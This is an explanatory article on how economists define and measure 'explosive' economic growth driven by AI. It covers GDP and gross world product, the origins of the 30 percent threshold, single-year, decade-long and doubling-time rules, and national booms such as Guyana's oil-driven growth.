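# Defining and Measuring Explosive Economic Growth

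## What is economic growth, and when is it called explosive?

Economic growth is an increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Since 1900, world output has grown by about 3 percent a year. Explosive growth usually means growth above 30 percent a year, roughly ten times that rate, which would double world output in under three years. The term appears mainly in research on how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might affect the economy, but the concepts behind it come from ordinary national accounting and growth theory.

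### How economists measure output

The usual measure of a single country's output is gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of the final goods and services it produces in a period such as a quarter or a year. A final good is one that goes to its last user. *Measuring GDP*, from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives the example of a miller who sells flour to a baker for $1 and a baker who sells the loaf for $3. GDP rises by $3, not $4, because the price of the bread already includes the cost of the flour, which is an intermediate good. Statisticians can reach the same $3 by adding up what each business contributes beyond its purchases ($1 from the miller, $2 from the baker), what final users spend, or the wages and profits that the production generates.

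GDP includes some things that nobody sells, such as defence and state schooling, but leaves out unpaid work. When the baker makes a loaf for the family, only the ingredients count. GDP is "gross" because it doesn't subtract the wear on machines and buildings. Subtracting that wear gives net domestic product.

Gross world product (GWP) is the combined GDP of all countries. Adding countries together requires a common currency, and the conversion can use either market exchange rates, at which currencies trade, or purchasing power parity (PPP) rates, at which equivalent sums would buy the same goods and services in each country. A haircut is cheaper in Bishkek than in New York, so PPP rates make poorer economies look larger, typically by a factor of two to four according to the IMF's explainer. The IMF's headline figure for world growth weights national growth rates by GDP at PPP, so emerging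 economies, which have lately grown faster than rich ones, count for more. In April 2026 the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1 percent for the year on its headline basis and 2.6 percent at market exchange rates, according to a summary by the brokerage JM Financial Services. Ten times the modern rate would therefore be 31 percent on the headline basis and 26 percent at market exchange rates.

Nominal output is measured at current prices. Statisticians calculate real output by adjusting nominal output for price changes, using a price index called a deflator. An economy with 30 percent inflation and no change in what it produces has nominal growth of 30 percent and real growth of zero. If nominal output rises by 40 percent while prices rise by 10 percent, real output grows by about 27 percent, since 1.40 / 1.10 = 1.27. Claims about explosive growth always concern real output, though choosing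 a deflator is itself difficult.

Total output also differs from output per person. GWP equals world population multiplied by average income, so it can double because population doubles, because average income doubles, or through smaller increases in both.

### Inputs and productivity

Growth models describe output as the result of combining inputs. The most common form is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Here Y is real output. K is capital, the stock of machines, buildings, software and similar assets. L is labour, the amount of work people do. The exponent a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly output responds to capital, and 1−a does the same for labour. A is total factor productivity, output per combined unit of labour and capital, which growth models treat as the level of technology.

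Because the two exponents add up to 1, doubling both capital and labour doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. Doubling capital alone does much less, because each added machine contributes less than the one before if the number of workers stays the same. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, set the labour exponent at 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for capital. With those values, doubling capital raises output by about 23 percent, and doubling output takes about ten times the capital.

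Statisticians do not observe A directly. They measure output, capital and labour, and attribute to A any output growth that the inputs do not account for. In the US private business sector in 2025, output rose by 2.6 percent and combined inputs by 1.7 percent, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put growth in total factor productivity at 0.8 percent (the figures are rounded). Although A is called "technology", it also includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses, according to the Bureau's *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook.

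### Compounding and doubling times

Growth compounds because each year's percentage increase applies to output that earlier growth has already enlarged. If output grows at an annual rate g, written as a fraction (0.03 for 3 percent), it becomes (1+g)^n times as large after n years. Its doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1+g), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Doubling time in years | Output after ten years, as a multiple of the start |
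|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 23.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 percent | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 15 percent | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 100 percent | 1.0 | 1,024 |

Because growth compounds, a tenfold rise in the annual growth rate raises the output added over a decade by much more than tenfold. Ten years of growth at 3 percent adds about a third to output, while ten years at 30 percent adds nearly thirteen times the original amount.

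Tom Davidson, writing for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), illustrates explosive growth with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950. At ten times the pace, it would have taken seven years. Davidson also writes that a decade of explosive growth would bring as much technological and economic progress as the last hundred years. This slightly overstates the growth in output. A century of 3 percent annual growth multiplies output about 19 times, while a decade at 30 percent multiplies it about 14 times. At 30 percent, matching the century's growth would take a little over eleven years.

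### The modern record

World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, according to the figures in Davidson's post, although growth rose between 1900 and 1960 as poorer countries began to catch up. The IMF put world growth at 3.5 percent in 2025 and forecast 3.1 percent for 2026, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). India, the fastest-growing major economy, grew by 7.7 percent in 2025, with a great deal of existing technology still to adopt. That rate would double its output in about nine years and is roughly a quarter of the explosive rate.

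Population growth accounts for a good part of the growth in total world output. The Maddison Project, a group of economic historians, estimates that world output per person rose from $2,021 in 1900 to $14,574 in 2016, according to the version of its data reproduced by Human Progress. That is an increase of about 1.7 percent a year, which leaves about 1.3 percent a year for population growth.

Economists often look instead at the frontier, meaning the country or countries with the most advanced technology and the highest output per person. Frontier countries can't grow by catching up with others, so their growth has to come from new technology and new investment. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts growth in frontier output per person at about 2 percent a year since 1900. The economist Charles Jones gives the same rate for the United States over 150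 years in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). At 2 percent, output per person doubles every 35 years and grows about 19-fold in 150 years. The total output of the advanced economies also grew by 2.0 percent in 2025 on the IMF's figures, but that number includes population growth.

The recent growth figures come from national accounts. The older ones are reconstructions, and the long series join several of them together. For example, Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* uses World Bank data from 1990 onwards and extends it backwards with growth rates from the Maddison Project and from earlier work by the historian Angus Maddison. The average since 1900 could plausibly be off by a few tenths of a percentage point, but that would make little difference to a comparison between 3 percent and 30 percent.

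### Why AI raised the question

In the production function above, people are the input that investment cannot produce. Suppose the number of workers stays fixed and productivity rises by 1 percent in a year. With a capital exponent of 0.3, capital would have to grow by about 132 percent for output to grow by 30 percent, and by a similar amount again the next year. Davidson makes the same point with laptops: after the first ten billion, another billion would add little to world output because there are not enough people to use them. If AI could do human work, investment could also increase L. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by counting AI systems and human workers together as labour. If capital and labour both grew by about 29 percent, the same 1 percent gain in productivity would be enough for 30 percent growth. Whether growth like this would happen depends on costs, regulation and the tasks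 that resist automation. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate, but expects such "weak links" to slow the acceleration.

### The common definition and what it leaves open

Davidson's 2021 report defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product (GWP) above 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu give a more exact definition, which requires that real GWP in some year, as statistical agencies measure it, exceed 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year. In its common form, the definition is real GWP growth of more than 30 percent in a year. People can accept this wording and still disagree about whether a given future would meet it, because it leaves five choices open: the threshold, the duration, the measure of output, whose output counts, and the evidence.

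Thirty percent is a round number near ten times the modern world growth rate, and other writers have drawn the line elsewhere. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, used a band of roughly 20 to 30 percent to define "transformative AI", meaning AI with very large economic effects. The choice within that band matters because output growing at 20 percent a year doubles in 3.8 years and reaches about six times its starting level after a decade, less than half the level it would reach at 30 percent. A threshold of "ten times faster" also depends on the baseline, since ten times the 2025 growth rate of the advanced economies would be 20 percent.

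Duration matters at least as much as the growth rate. One year at 30 percent followed by a return to 3 percent would leave output about 26 percent above the level that steady 3 percent growth would have produced. Ten consecutive years at 30 percent would leave it at about ten times that level. Davidson's examples plainly involve several years of such growth, whereas a single year is enough under Erdil and Besiroglu's wording, provided that output exceeds its previous peak by the full 30 percent. They use the peak to exclude a world economy that collapses in a disaster and then recovers quickly.

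The difference between total and per-person growth is minor at these speeds. If population grows by 1 percent a year, 30 percent growth in total output is 28.7 percent growth per person. Other choices about how to measure output make a larger difference. In an economy that puts its resources into short-lived equipment, gross output can grow much faster than net output, because so much of what the economy makes only replaces what has worn out. And when new products appear and old ones become cheap very quickly, the real growth rate depends heavily on how statisticians compare prices from one year to the next.

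Most definitions of explosive growth refer to the world as a whole. If a country that produces a quarter of world output grew by 30 percent in a year while everyone else grew by 3 percent, world growth would be just under 10 percent. For world growth to reach 30 percent with the others still at 3 percent, that country would have to grow by 111 percent. Forecasting explosive growth in one leading country or industry is therefore a much weaker claim than forecasting it for gross world product (GWP). A further question is whether output counts if AI systems produce it for other AI systems and people consume little of it.

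Finally, anyone defining explosive growth has to specify what evidence would show that it had occurred. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on statistical agencies that work under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies, include new kinds of product, and sample prices often enough. This is a sensible safeguard against bad data, but if the agencies fell behind a fast-changing economy, the published figure would no longer settle the question, and people would have to argue about what a better agency would have found. Official figures are slow even in ordinary times, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics marks its productivity estimates for the latest year as preliminary. An economy that doubles every 2.6 years would be about 30 percent larger by the time a figure appeared a year late. Anyone who wanted an earlier answer would have to track something more immediate, such as electricity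 use or computing capacity, and justify linking it to GWP.

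## Where does the 30 percent threshold come from?

The 30 percent threshold is ten times the modern growth rate, and the factor of ten comes mainly from a comparison with the Industrial Revolution. In growth models, nothing special happens when an economy reaches 30 percent a year. Earlier estimates of how fast a transformed economy might grow gave other numbers, some far higher, and a threshold of 20 percent is also still in use.

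### Hanson's growth eras

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Three eras described the data reasonably well: hunting, farming and industry, each with a roughly constant growth rate. Output grew a few hundredfold during each era, and each era's growth rate was about a hundred times the previous one's. Hanson took this as weak evidence that a new era might begin within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

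*Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a short message announcing the work, gave a wider range of possible doubling times for the next era, from one month to four years. The economy was doubling every 15 years at the time. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19 percent a year, while a one-month doubling time means output grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Growth of 30 percent a year is near the slow end of this range.

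These forecasts assume that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones. Hanson states this condition in the passage quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. Three eras contain only two transitions, which are weak evidence of a pattern. For the remote past, Hanson also relied on a series that joins output figures to older population figures, so the earliest growth rates depend on population estimates.

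Hanson's 2001 model of an economy with machine intelligence came closer to the later threshold. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarize it, expensive machines at first do only the jobs in which they have the greatest advantage over people, and eventually they do most jobs. Output grows by 4.3 percent a year before this change and by about 40 percent a year after it, which is close to the rate at which computing capacity improves in the model. Hanson calculated this ninefold increase from assumptions about computers rather than setting a growth threshold in advance.

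### From the Industrial Revolution to 30 percent

The 30 percent threshold comes most directly from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra adapted a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, and defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's course as the Industrial Revolution had. To quantify that impact, she compared rough growth rates for GWP, which grew by about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and about 1 percent a year after 1850. A tenfold rise from today's rate of 2 to 3 percent would give 20 to 30 percent.

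Cotra's definition requires AI to cause the growth as well as a certain growth rate, which makes it harder to check. If world growth rose tenfold while software's share of the economy stayed where it is now, people could reasonably disagree about whether software was responsible. Davidson's definition of explosive growth leaves the cause out, so a world economy growing at 31 percent a year qualifies whatever the reason.

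Davidson wrote the 2021 report partly to test Cotra's forecast. If economists had strong reasons to expect growth of about 3 percent a year until 2100, transformative AI in Cotra's sense could not arrive this century. The threshold therefore had to be close to Cotra's, and Davidson used the top of her range. However, if AI drove world growth to 25 percent a year, it would meet Cotra's definition but not Davidson's, so evidence that growth will stay below 30 percent is not quite evidence that transformative AI won't arrive.

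Davidson also finds tenfold increases in growth over a longer history. In the data that David Roodman, another colleague, used to model long-run growth, GWP growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The next tenfold increase would bring it to 30 percent. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) illustrates this speed with mobile phones. The first commercial model went on sale in 1983, and by 2021 around 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the pace, that change would have taken four years. Some fields, such as fundamental physics, could continue at their present pace if others advanced fast enough to make overall progress ten times faster.

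The factor of ten depends on which periods one compares. Cotra's two growth rates are about 150 years apart, whereas Davidson's last step took roughly 500 years. Hanson compared farming as a whole with industry as a whole and got a factor of about a hundred. A hundredfold speed-up would cut an economy's doubling time from 15 years to 55 days.

Erdil and Besiroglu adopted the 30 percent threshold in 2023 as a common standard for judging arguments about AI and growth, and added the rule about earlier peaks. They also used it in calculations, where the choice of threshold affects how difficult explosive growth appears to be. In one of their models, an economy invests part of its output in AI systems that do human work. If a system that replaces one worker costs $15,000, the economy has to save about 20 percent of its output to grow by 30 percent a year. Western countries have historically saved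 about that much. If depreciation is ignored, growth in this model is proportional to the saving rate, so a threshold of 20 percent would require saving only about 13 percent of output, and a threshold of 15 percent would require about 10 percent.

### Ten times which growth rate?

The threshold for "ten times faster" growth depends on which growth rate is multiplied by ten. It is 30 percent using the growth rate of total world output, but 20 percent using that of frontier output per person. The table multiplies these two rates and three others from the previous section by ten.

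| Growth rate to multiply | Percent a year | Ten times that rate | Doubling time in years | Size after ten years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output per person, 1900–2016 | 1.7 | 17 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Frontier output per person since 1900 | 2.0 | 20 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| World output, 2026 forecast at market exchange rates | 2.6 | 26 | 3.0 | 10.1 |
| World output since 1900 | 3.0 | 30 | 2.6 | 13.8 |
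| World output in 2025, IMF headline figure | 3.5 | 35 | 2.3 | 20.1 |

Some of the standard definitions mix these baselines. Erdil and Besiroglu describe explosive growth as ten times what is typical in today's frontier economies. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary from Epoch AI, where both worked, does the same. But their formal definition sets the threshold at 30 percent growth in GWP. These match if frontier economies typically grow by 3 percent in total, for instance 2 percent per person plus 1 percent from population growth. Ten times the advanced economies' actual growth in 2025 would be 20 percent.

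The same confusion appears in *The Great Inflection?*, a spring 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu about growth at least ten times as fast as the past century's, for a decade or more. Clancy took the baseline to be 2 percent per person and arrived at 20 percent, which would compress about 90 years of progress into ten. If population grew by 1 percent a year, that would correspond to 21.2 percent growth in total output. Besiroglu also spoke of about 20 percent, but for GWP, where ten times the past century's rate is 30 percent. Clancy thought that explosive growth, if it came, would probably be near the low end of the range, so much of what he had in mind might fall short of 30 percent.

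Davidson's report changes its baseline in an appendix that sorts possible futures into categories. The appendix uses GWP per person, and counts growth as explosive if it stays above 30 percent for more than ten years. That threshold is fifteen times the frontier's growth rate of 2 percent. The next category down, a "significant growth increase", runs from 5 to 30 percent, so it includes both an economy that doubles every 14 years and one that doubles in under three.

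Davidson gives two reasons for using total output in the rest of the report: it is what he set out to forecast, and its long-run history provides the strongest argument for explosive growth. The long-run history helps with the forecast but doesn't show that total output is the quantity people should care about.

### Fixed rates, multiples and other lines

Another difference is that a threshold set as a multiple of ordinary growth changes over time, unlike a fixed rate. On the IMF's headline figures, ten times current world growth was 35 percent in 2025 and would be 31 percent in 2026. Using a century's average avoids such jumps, but the threshold would still shift if ordinary growth slowly rose or fell.

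There is some reason to expect growth rates to fall over time. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity grows by increments that do not get larger as its level rises. Suppose an index of productivity stands at 100 and gains one point a year. Its growth rate is 1 percent now and will be 0.5 percent when the index reaches 200. A threshold set at ten times the current rate would fall from 10 percent to 5 percent, even though the yearly gain had not changed. A fixed threshold of 30 percent is easier to check and harder to reinterpret afterwards, but if growth slows in this way, it will eventually mean much more than "ten times faster".

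Lower thresholds are also possible. Growth of 15 percent is five times the modern world rate. "Double-digit" growth starts at 10 percent, and whether that is remarkable depends on the size of the economy. East Asian economies have often grown that fast while catching up with richer ones, as Clancy and Besiroglu discuss, and China averaged 9.5 percent from 1979 to 2018, according to figures in Davidson's report. For the world as a whole, 10 percent would be more than three times the modern average.

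Explosive growth can also be described without a specific rate. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) describes a boundary in the growth of computing and AI after which economic growth "will accelerate sharply". The paper's abstract attaches no percentage to this boundary. Nordhaus treats the substitutability between information and conventional inputs as the key question, so the idea concerns whether growth accelerates more than how high it is. An economy could pass such a boundary while growing at 5 percent, well below the 30 percent threshold.

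The choice between a 20 and a 30 percent threshold makes little difference to a forecast in which growth accelerates quickly. In one of Davidson's examples, the growth rate rises in proportion to output. Output then has to increase by half to take growth from 20 to 30 percent, which takes about two years at those rates. The choice matters more if growth is expected to level off at 25 percent, because that forecast counts as explosive only under the lower threshold.

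### One country or the whole world

Davidson argues that a single country could cause explosive growth in GWP. Even if most governments restricted AI, a country that removed the obstacles could grow so fast that its economy came to dominate the world total. At first, though, the effect on GWP would be limited. In the earlier example, where an economy with a quarter of world output grows by 30 percent and the rest by 3 percent, world growth is only 9.75 percent.

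Suppose the two growth rates continue and relative prices stay the same. After seven years the fast economy produces 63 percent of world output, and world growth reaches 20 percent. After twenty years its share is 97 percent and world growth is just over 29 percent. World growth never reaches 30 percent, because it is an average of 30 percent and a lower rate. Davidson's argument therefore holds only if the leading country grows faster than the threshold or the others speed up as well. If the leader grew by 40 percent a year, world growth would pass 30 percent in the eighth year. By then the leader's output would have risen more than tenfold.

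The world figure can also rise without any advance at the frontier. At market exchange rates, average output per person worldwide is roughly a sixth of the American level. If growth in the rest of the world raised that average to today's American level in a little under seven years, GWP would grow by about 30 percent a year, even though nobody had become richer than Americans are now. This would be extraordinary, but it is different from the technological acceleration that most writers on explosive growth have in mind.

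### Objections to the rate and to GWP

No country has sustained growth anywhere near 30 percent, and a common objection is that this alone makes such growth highly improbable. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have failed before, because growth of 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent after 1900 were both well outside what people had previously experienced. He adds that 30 percent is only about three times the rate China achieved, and that people already run businesses that grow this fast. The comparison with businesses is weak, since the world economy can't grow by attracting workers and customers from elsewhere, as a firm can.

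The historical reply is stronger, but it depends on ratios between very small numbers. If growth before the modern era was 0.3 percent, it has since risen tenfold to about 3 percent, and another tenfold rise would bring it to 30 percent. If it was 0.03 percent, it has risen a hundredfold, and another hundredfold rise would bring it to 300 percent. In either case the increase was a little under 3 percentage points, and a second increase of that size would bring world growth to only about 6 percent. Restricting the comparison to growth rates that lasted through several doublings of output would prevent anyone from choosing an arbitrarily low starting rate, but the measurements would still be poor. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, in which case there was no step from 0.03 to 0.3 percent. The record shows that growth can rise far above its earlier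 range, but it is little help in predicting whether the next rate would be 6, 30 or 300 percent.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay responding to both Davidson and Erdil and Besiroglu, argues that even ordinary growth is more demanding than it sounds. At 3.5 percent a year, the world economy would be about 30 times as large in a century, which would require profound changes in technology and resource use. At 30 percent, the same increase would take 13 years. According to the essay, AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time, and growth is unlikely to reach 30 percent on a sustained basis. This objection applies more to Davidson's ten-year version than to Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, which a single exceptional year can satisfy. The essay also shows that the threshold is high enough for someone to hold a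 radical view of AI's effects and still reject explosive growth.

Anton Korinek, an economist who reviewed a draft of Davidson's report, objected to the choice of GWP. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, he begins by asking "growth in what?" A new server farm counts in GWP as a final good, but much of what an AI system running on it would use, such as energy and maintenance, is intermediate output. AI systems could therefore multiply quickly while GWP barely changed. If they drove up the price of energy, real output for humans might even fall.

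Korinek illustrates this with two islands. The humans on one sell oil to the AIs on the other, whose technology doubles every year. The services the humans buy in return are excellent but make up a small part of their spending, so human GDP grows modestly. A measure of output designed for the AIs would nearly double each year. Korinek considered this kind of future one of the central possibilities.

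Davidson kept GWP as the measure and mentioned Korinek's idea in a footnote as one reason to think 30 percent growth might be possible. But in Korinek's scenario, the AI economy grows that fast while GWP growth stays below the threshold. This is a serious problem for Cotra's original purpose, because AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did without meeting a test based on GWP.

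## Does one exceptional year count, or must fast growth last?

A definition of explosive growth needs a rule about time, whatever measure of output it uses. For Erdil and Besiroglu a single year is enough, while Clancy and Besiroglu debated growth that lasts a decade or more. Another kind of rule, common in discussions of how suddenly AI might change the world, is based on how quickly output doubles. The choice of rule can change which economies qualify. An economy that grows sixfold in ten years can fail a test that another economy passes by growing 76 percent.

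### One year, measured from the peak

With Y_t for real GWP in year t, the rule of Erdil and Besiroglu can be written as

Y_t > 1.3 × max(Y_s), taken over all earlier years s

The maximum matters only when output has fallen. Suppose output falls from 100 to 70 and then rises to 95. It grows by 36 percent in the last year (95/70 = 1.357), which a rule based on ordinary annual growth would count as explosive. But output is still 5 percent below its old peak, and most of the growth comes from restarting production that had stopped. To pass the peak rule in that year, output would have to rise from 70 to more than 130, an increase of about 86 percent.

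The rule can also delay recognition of a real boom. If output keeps growing by 35 percent a year, it reaches 128 the next year and 173 the year after. The 128 is only 28 percent above the old peak, so growth first qualifies as explosive in the third year of the boom. For the world as a whole, the delay would usually be short or absent, because annual GWP has rarely fallen by much in modern times. After a fall of 3 percent, roughly what the pandemic caused in 2020, growth of just over 34 percent would be enough to qualify without delay.

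GWP is a total for the year, so a jump in the middle of a year is split between two annual growth rates. If the pace of production rises by 35 percent on 1 July and then stays level, annual output grows by 17.5 percent that year and 14.9 percent the next, and neither year qualifies. A jump on that date would have to exceed 60 percent for either year to qualify. The single-year rule therefore excludes some short bursts that seem to meet it, though a one-off rise in the level of output still counts if it is large and quick enough.

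### A decade at ten times the usual rate

Clancy and Besiroglu required growth at this pace, which Clancy took to be 20 percent a year, to be "sustained for at least a decade". That could mean that growth reaches 20 percent in each of the ten years, or that it averages 20 percent over the decade. If every year must reach 20 percent, a single year at 19 percent disqualifies the decade. If only the average counts, a decade with nine years of 3 percent growth qualifies as long as output grows 4.75-fold in the other year. Neither debater chose between these readings, which hardly mattered for a conversation but would matter for a bet.

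Duration did matter to their disagreement. Clancy noticed that Besiroglu's case allowed for a temporary bout of explosive growth, which would end when tasks only people can do began to limit output. Besiroglu also expected sudden spurts whenever AI took over a task that had been a bottleneck. A spurt of two or three years would satisfy the single-year rule, but we could learn little from it about whether growth would meet the decade rule.

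The probabilities they gave are hard to compare with others for the same reason. Besiroglu gave AI about an 80 percent chance of matching human abilities this century, and put a 65 percent chance on decade-long explosive growth once AI automates most tasks. Multiplying these gives 52 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu, who require only one qualifying year, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. The decade rule requires growth to last longer, but its threshold is lower if it means 20 percent, so growth could meet either rule without meeting the other. The estimates may also be similar because Besiroglu expected such growth to continue once it started.

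### Which doubling comes first?

Doubling rules combine speed and duration in one condition. The best known is AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of "slow takeoff". Takeoff is the transition from AI having a small influence on the world to its having an overwhelming one. It is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles (quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, 2020). Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling should also precede a two-year doubling.

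"Complete" means the four-year doubling, at an average of 19 percent a year, must finish before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise almost any one-year doubling would satisfy the rule, since output also doubles over any four years that include one, unless it falls in the other three.

This rule classifies how growth accelerates, and both of its outcomes involve growth far above 30 percent. It is less clear how to classify an economy that doubles every four years but never in a single year. The rule also doesn't entirely exclude spikes, since one year of 84 percent growth and three years of 3 percent growth would double the economy in four years.

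Slow takeoff in this sense can be very fast by ordinary standards. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times that amount. Four years before that doubling begins, AI output is only 1/81 of human output. The total therefore roughly doubles over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling. If AI output instead quadrupled every year and human output grew by 3 percent a year, the total would rise by only about two thirds in the four years before the first one-year doubling. Takeoff would then count as fast, though both futures would look abrupt to anyone living through them.

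Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, describes a more abrupt path. New technologies take several years to spread widely enough to affect GWP. Before the first useful AI products have spread that far, research speeds up so much that far more powerful technologies arrive. Annual growth then goes from 3 percent to 300 percent without a period at 30 percent or a four-year doubling of GWP in between.

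Whether takeoff counts as slow or fast can also depend on how intervals are measured. Suppose that after a long period at 3 percent, growth rises to 9, 27, 81 and 243 percent in successive years. On year-end figures, output first doubles within one year in the 243 percent year. It grew 2.6-fold in the four years before that, so takeoff is slow. But the rule refers to any one-year interval. If growth is steady within each year, the first twelve-month period in which output doubles starts about eight weeks into the 81 percent year. Output rose by only 60 percent in the four years before that point, so takeoff is fast.

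AI Impacts used estimates of GWP back to prehistory to check whether anything faster than a slow takeoff would be unprecedented. It generalised the rule to any doubling in n years that no doubling in 4n years had preceded, and found two apparent cases. GWP doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled in as little as 4,000 years before, and it doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC with no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. The second case coincides with the beginning of agriculture, and the estimates for that period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution is not another case, because its shorter doublings followed somewhat longer ones.

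In a near miss from the same data, GWP doubled in the 300 years after 1300, having failed to double in the previous 1,200, but it had declined between 1100 and 1300. Christiano's wording sets no condition about GWP's previous peak, so recovery from a disaster could count as either of the doublings.

### Ten-year paths through the rules

The table applies the rules to six invented paths, with population held constant so that total and per-person growth are the same. The decade rule uses Clancy's 20 percent, and the doubling rule uses year-end figures.

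| Growth over ten years | Final output, as a multiple of the start | One year above 130 percent of the peak | At least 20 percent every year | At least 20 percent on average | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year at 35 percent, nine at 3 | 1.76 | Pass | Fail | Fail | None |
| Ten years at 20 percent | 6.2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Four-year only |
| Ten years at 31 percent | 14.9 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Four-year only |
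| Three years at 50 percent, seven at 10 | 6.6 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Four-year only |
| Nine years at 3 percent, one at 300 | 5.2 | Pass | Fail | Fail | One-year first |
| A fall of 30 percent, a rise of 36, eight years at 3 | 1.2 | Fail | Fail | Fail | None |

In the first two rows, ten years of 20 percent growth leave an economy three and a half times as large as one exceptional year does, and would change people's lives far more, but only the exceptional year meets the single-year rule. The single-year and decade rules conflict partly because they use different thresholds. If both used 20 percent, any economy that met the decade rule would also meet the single-year rule, provided that it did not start from a slump. If both used 30 percent, the second path would pass only in the doubling column.

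The fifth path fails the decade rule because its boom has just begun. Its economy has already quadrupled in one year, but anyone applying the rule would have to wait up to nine more years to know whether that growth counts as explosive.

### What national booms show

Individual countries have grown by more than 30 percent in a single year for reasons that have little to do with technological acceleration. Guyana, which began producing oil at the end of 2019, is the clearest recent case. The IMF's *Guyana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) reports real growth of 33.8 percent in 2023, 43.6 percent in 2024, and an average of 47 percent for 2022 to 2024. That average implies growth of more than 60 percent in 2022. Output a little more than tripled in three years, and each year meets a national version of the peak rule.

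Most of this growth came from crude oil. Production rose 58 percent, from 142 million barrels in 2023 to 225 million in 2024, and real output in the oil sector rose by the same proportion. The rest of the economy grew by 12 to 13 percent a year, which is very fast but well short of explosive. Guyana has about 814,000 people, and its output in 2024 was around 0.02 percent of the world's, so its best years added less than a hundredth of a percentage point to world growth. Guyana also relied on larger economies to buy its oil and supply its drilling equipment, whereas the world as a whole has no outside economy to trade with.

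Growth since then has been uneven. The finance minister put it at 19.3 percent for 2025, according to Newsroom's *Budget 2026* (2026). The World Bank puts it at 15.4 percent and links the expansion in oil to the launch of a new production vessel. The two figures differ by 3.9 percentage points, which is more than world output grows in a normal year. President Irfaan Ali then announced growth of 33.3 percent for the first half of 2026 (Ruiz, *Guyana Economy Grew 33.3% in First Half of 2026, Ali Says*, 2026).

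Guyana could meet the decade rule on its looser reading. After total output tripled in the three years from 2022 to 2024, growth of about 10 percent a year until 2031 would bring the ten-year average to 20 percent. In 2025 the IMF expected growth to average 14 percent over the following five years. A long window reduces the influence of a boom, but three extreme years can still lift the average past the threshold when growth in the other years looks ordinary.

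The peak rule is meant to exclude recoveries like Libya's in 2012. Libya's output fell by half or more during the 2011 civil war, depending on the estimate, then roughly doubled in 2012 as oil exports resumed. This was among the fastest annual growth any country has recorded, but output was still below its 2010 level, so the year does not qualify under the peak rule. It would count as a one-year doubling under a national version of Christiano's rule.

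The peak rule would not have excluded Ireland's growth in 2015. Real GDP rose by about a quarter that year, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property and other assets to Irish subsidiaries, and the income from those assets became part of Irish output. Ireland was not recovering from a slump, and its GDP stayed at the higher level afterwards. Its growth fell short of 30 percent but would have passed a single-year test set at 20 percent. In a world total, such transfers should largely cancel out, since output recorded in Ireland is no longer recorded elsewhere. This is a good reason to apply single-year rules only to GWP and to be wary of national figures offered as signs that explosive growth has begun.

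### How economists identify growth accelerations

Development economists met the same problem at much lower speeds. They wanted to find the moments when countries moved to faster growth, without counting every good harvest or post-war recovery. The standard method comes from Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year. It uses GDP per person and has three conditions for an acceleration that starts in year t:

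- growth from t to t+7 is at least 3.5 percent a year
- that rate is at least 2 percentage points higher than growth from t−7 to t
- output per person in t+7 is at least as high as in any year up to t

Each growth rate is the slope of a trend line fitted to the logarithms of eight annual figures, so it doesn't depend only on the first and last years. When several neighbouring years qualify as the start, the method uses the one where a break in the trend fits the data best.

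The filter found 83 accelerations in 110 countries, with possible starting years from 1957 to 1992. The number depends heavily on the required duration. A five-year window gives 125 episodes, and a ten-year window gives only 37. Changing the growth threshold has less effect. Raising it from 3.5 to 4 percent leaves 68 episodes, and lowering it to 3 percent gives 90. Hausmann and colleagues call their settings defensible but "admittedly arbitrary".

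Fast growth did not always last, even after eight years of it. In 16 of the 69 episodes with enough later data, output per person shrank over roughly the next decade, and in another 16 it grew by less than 2 percent a year.

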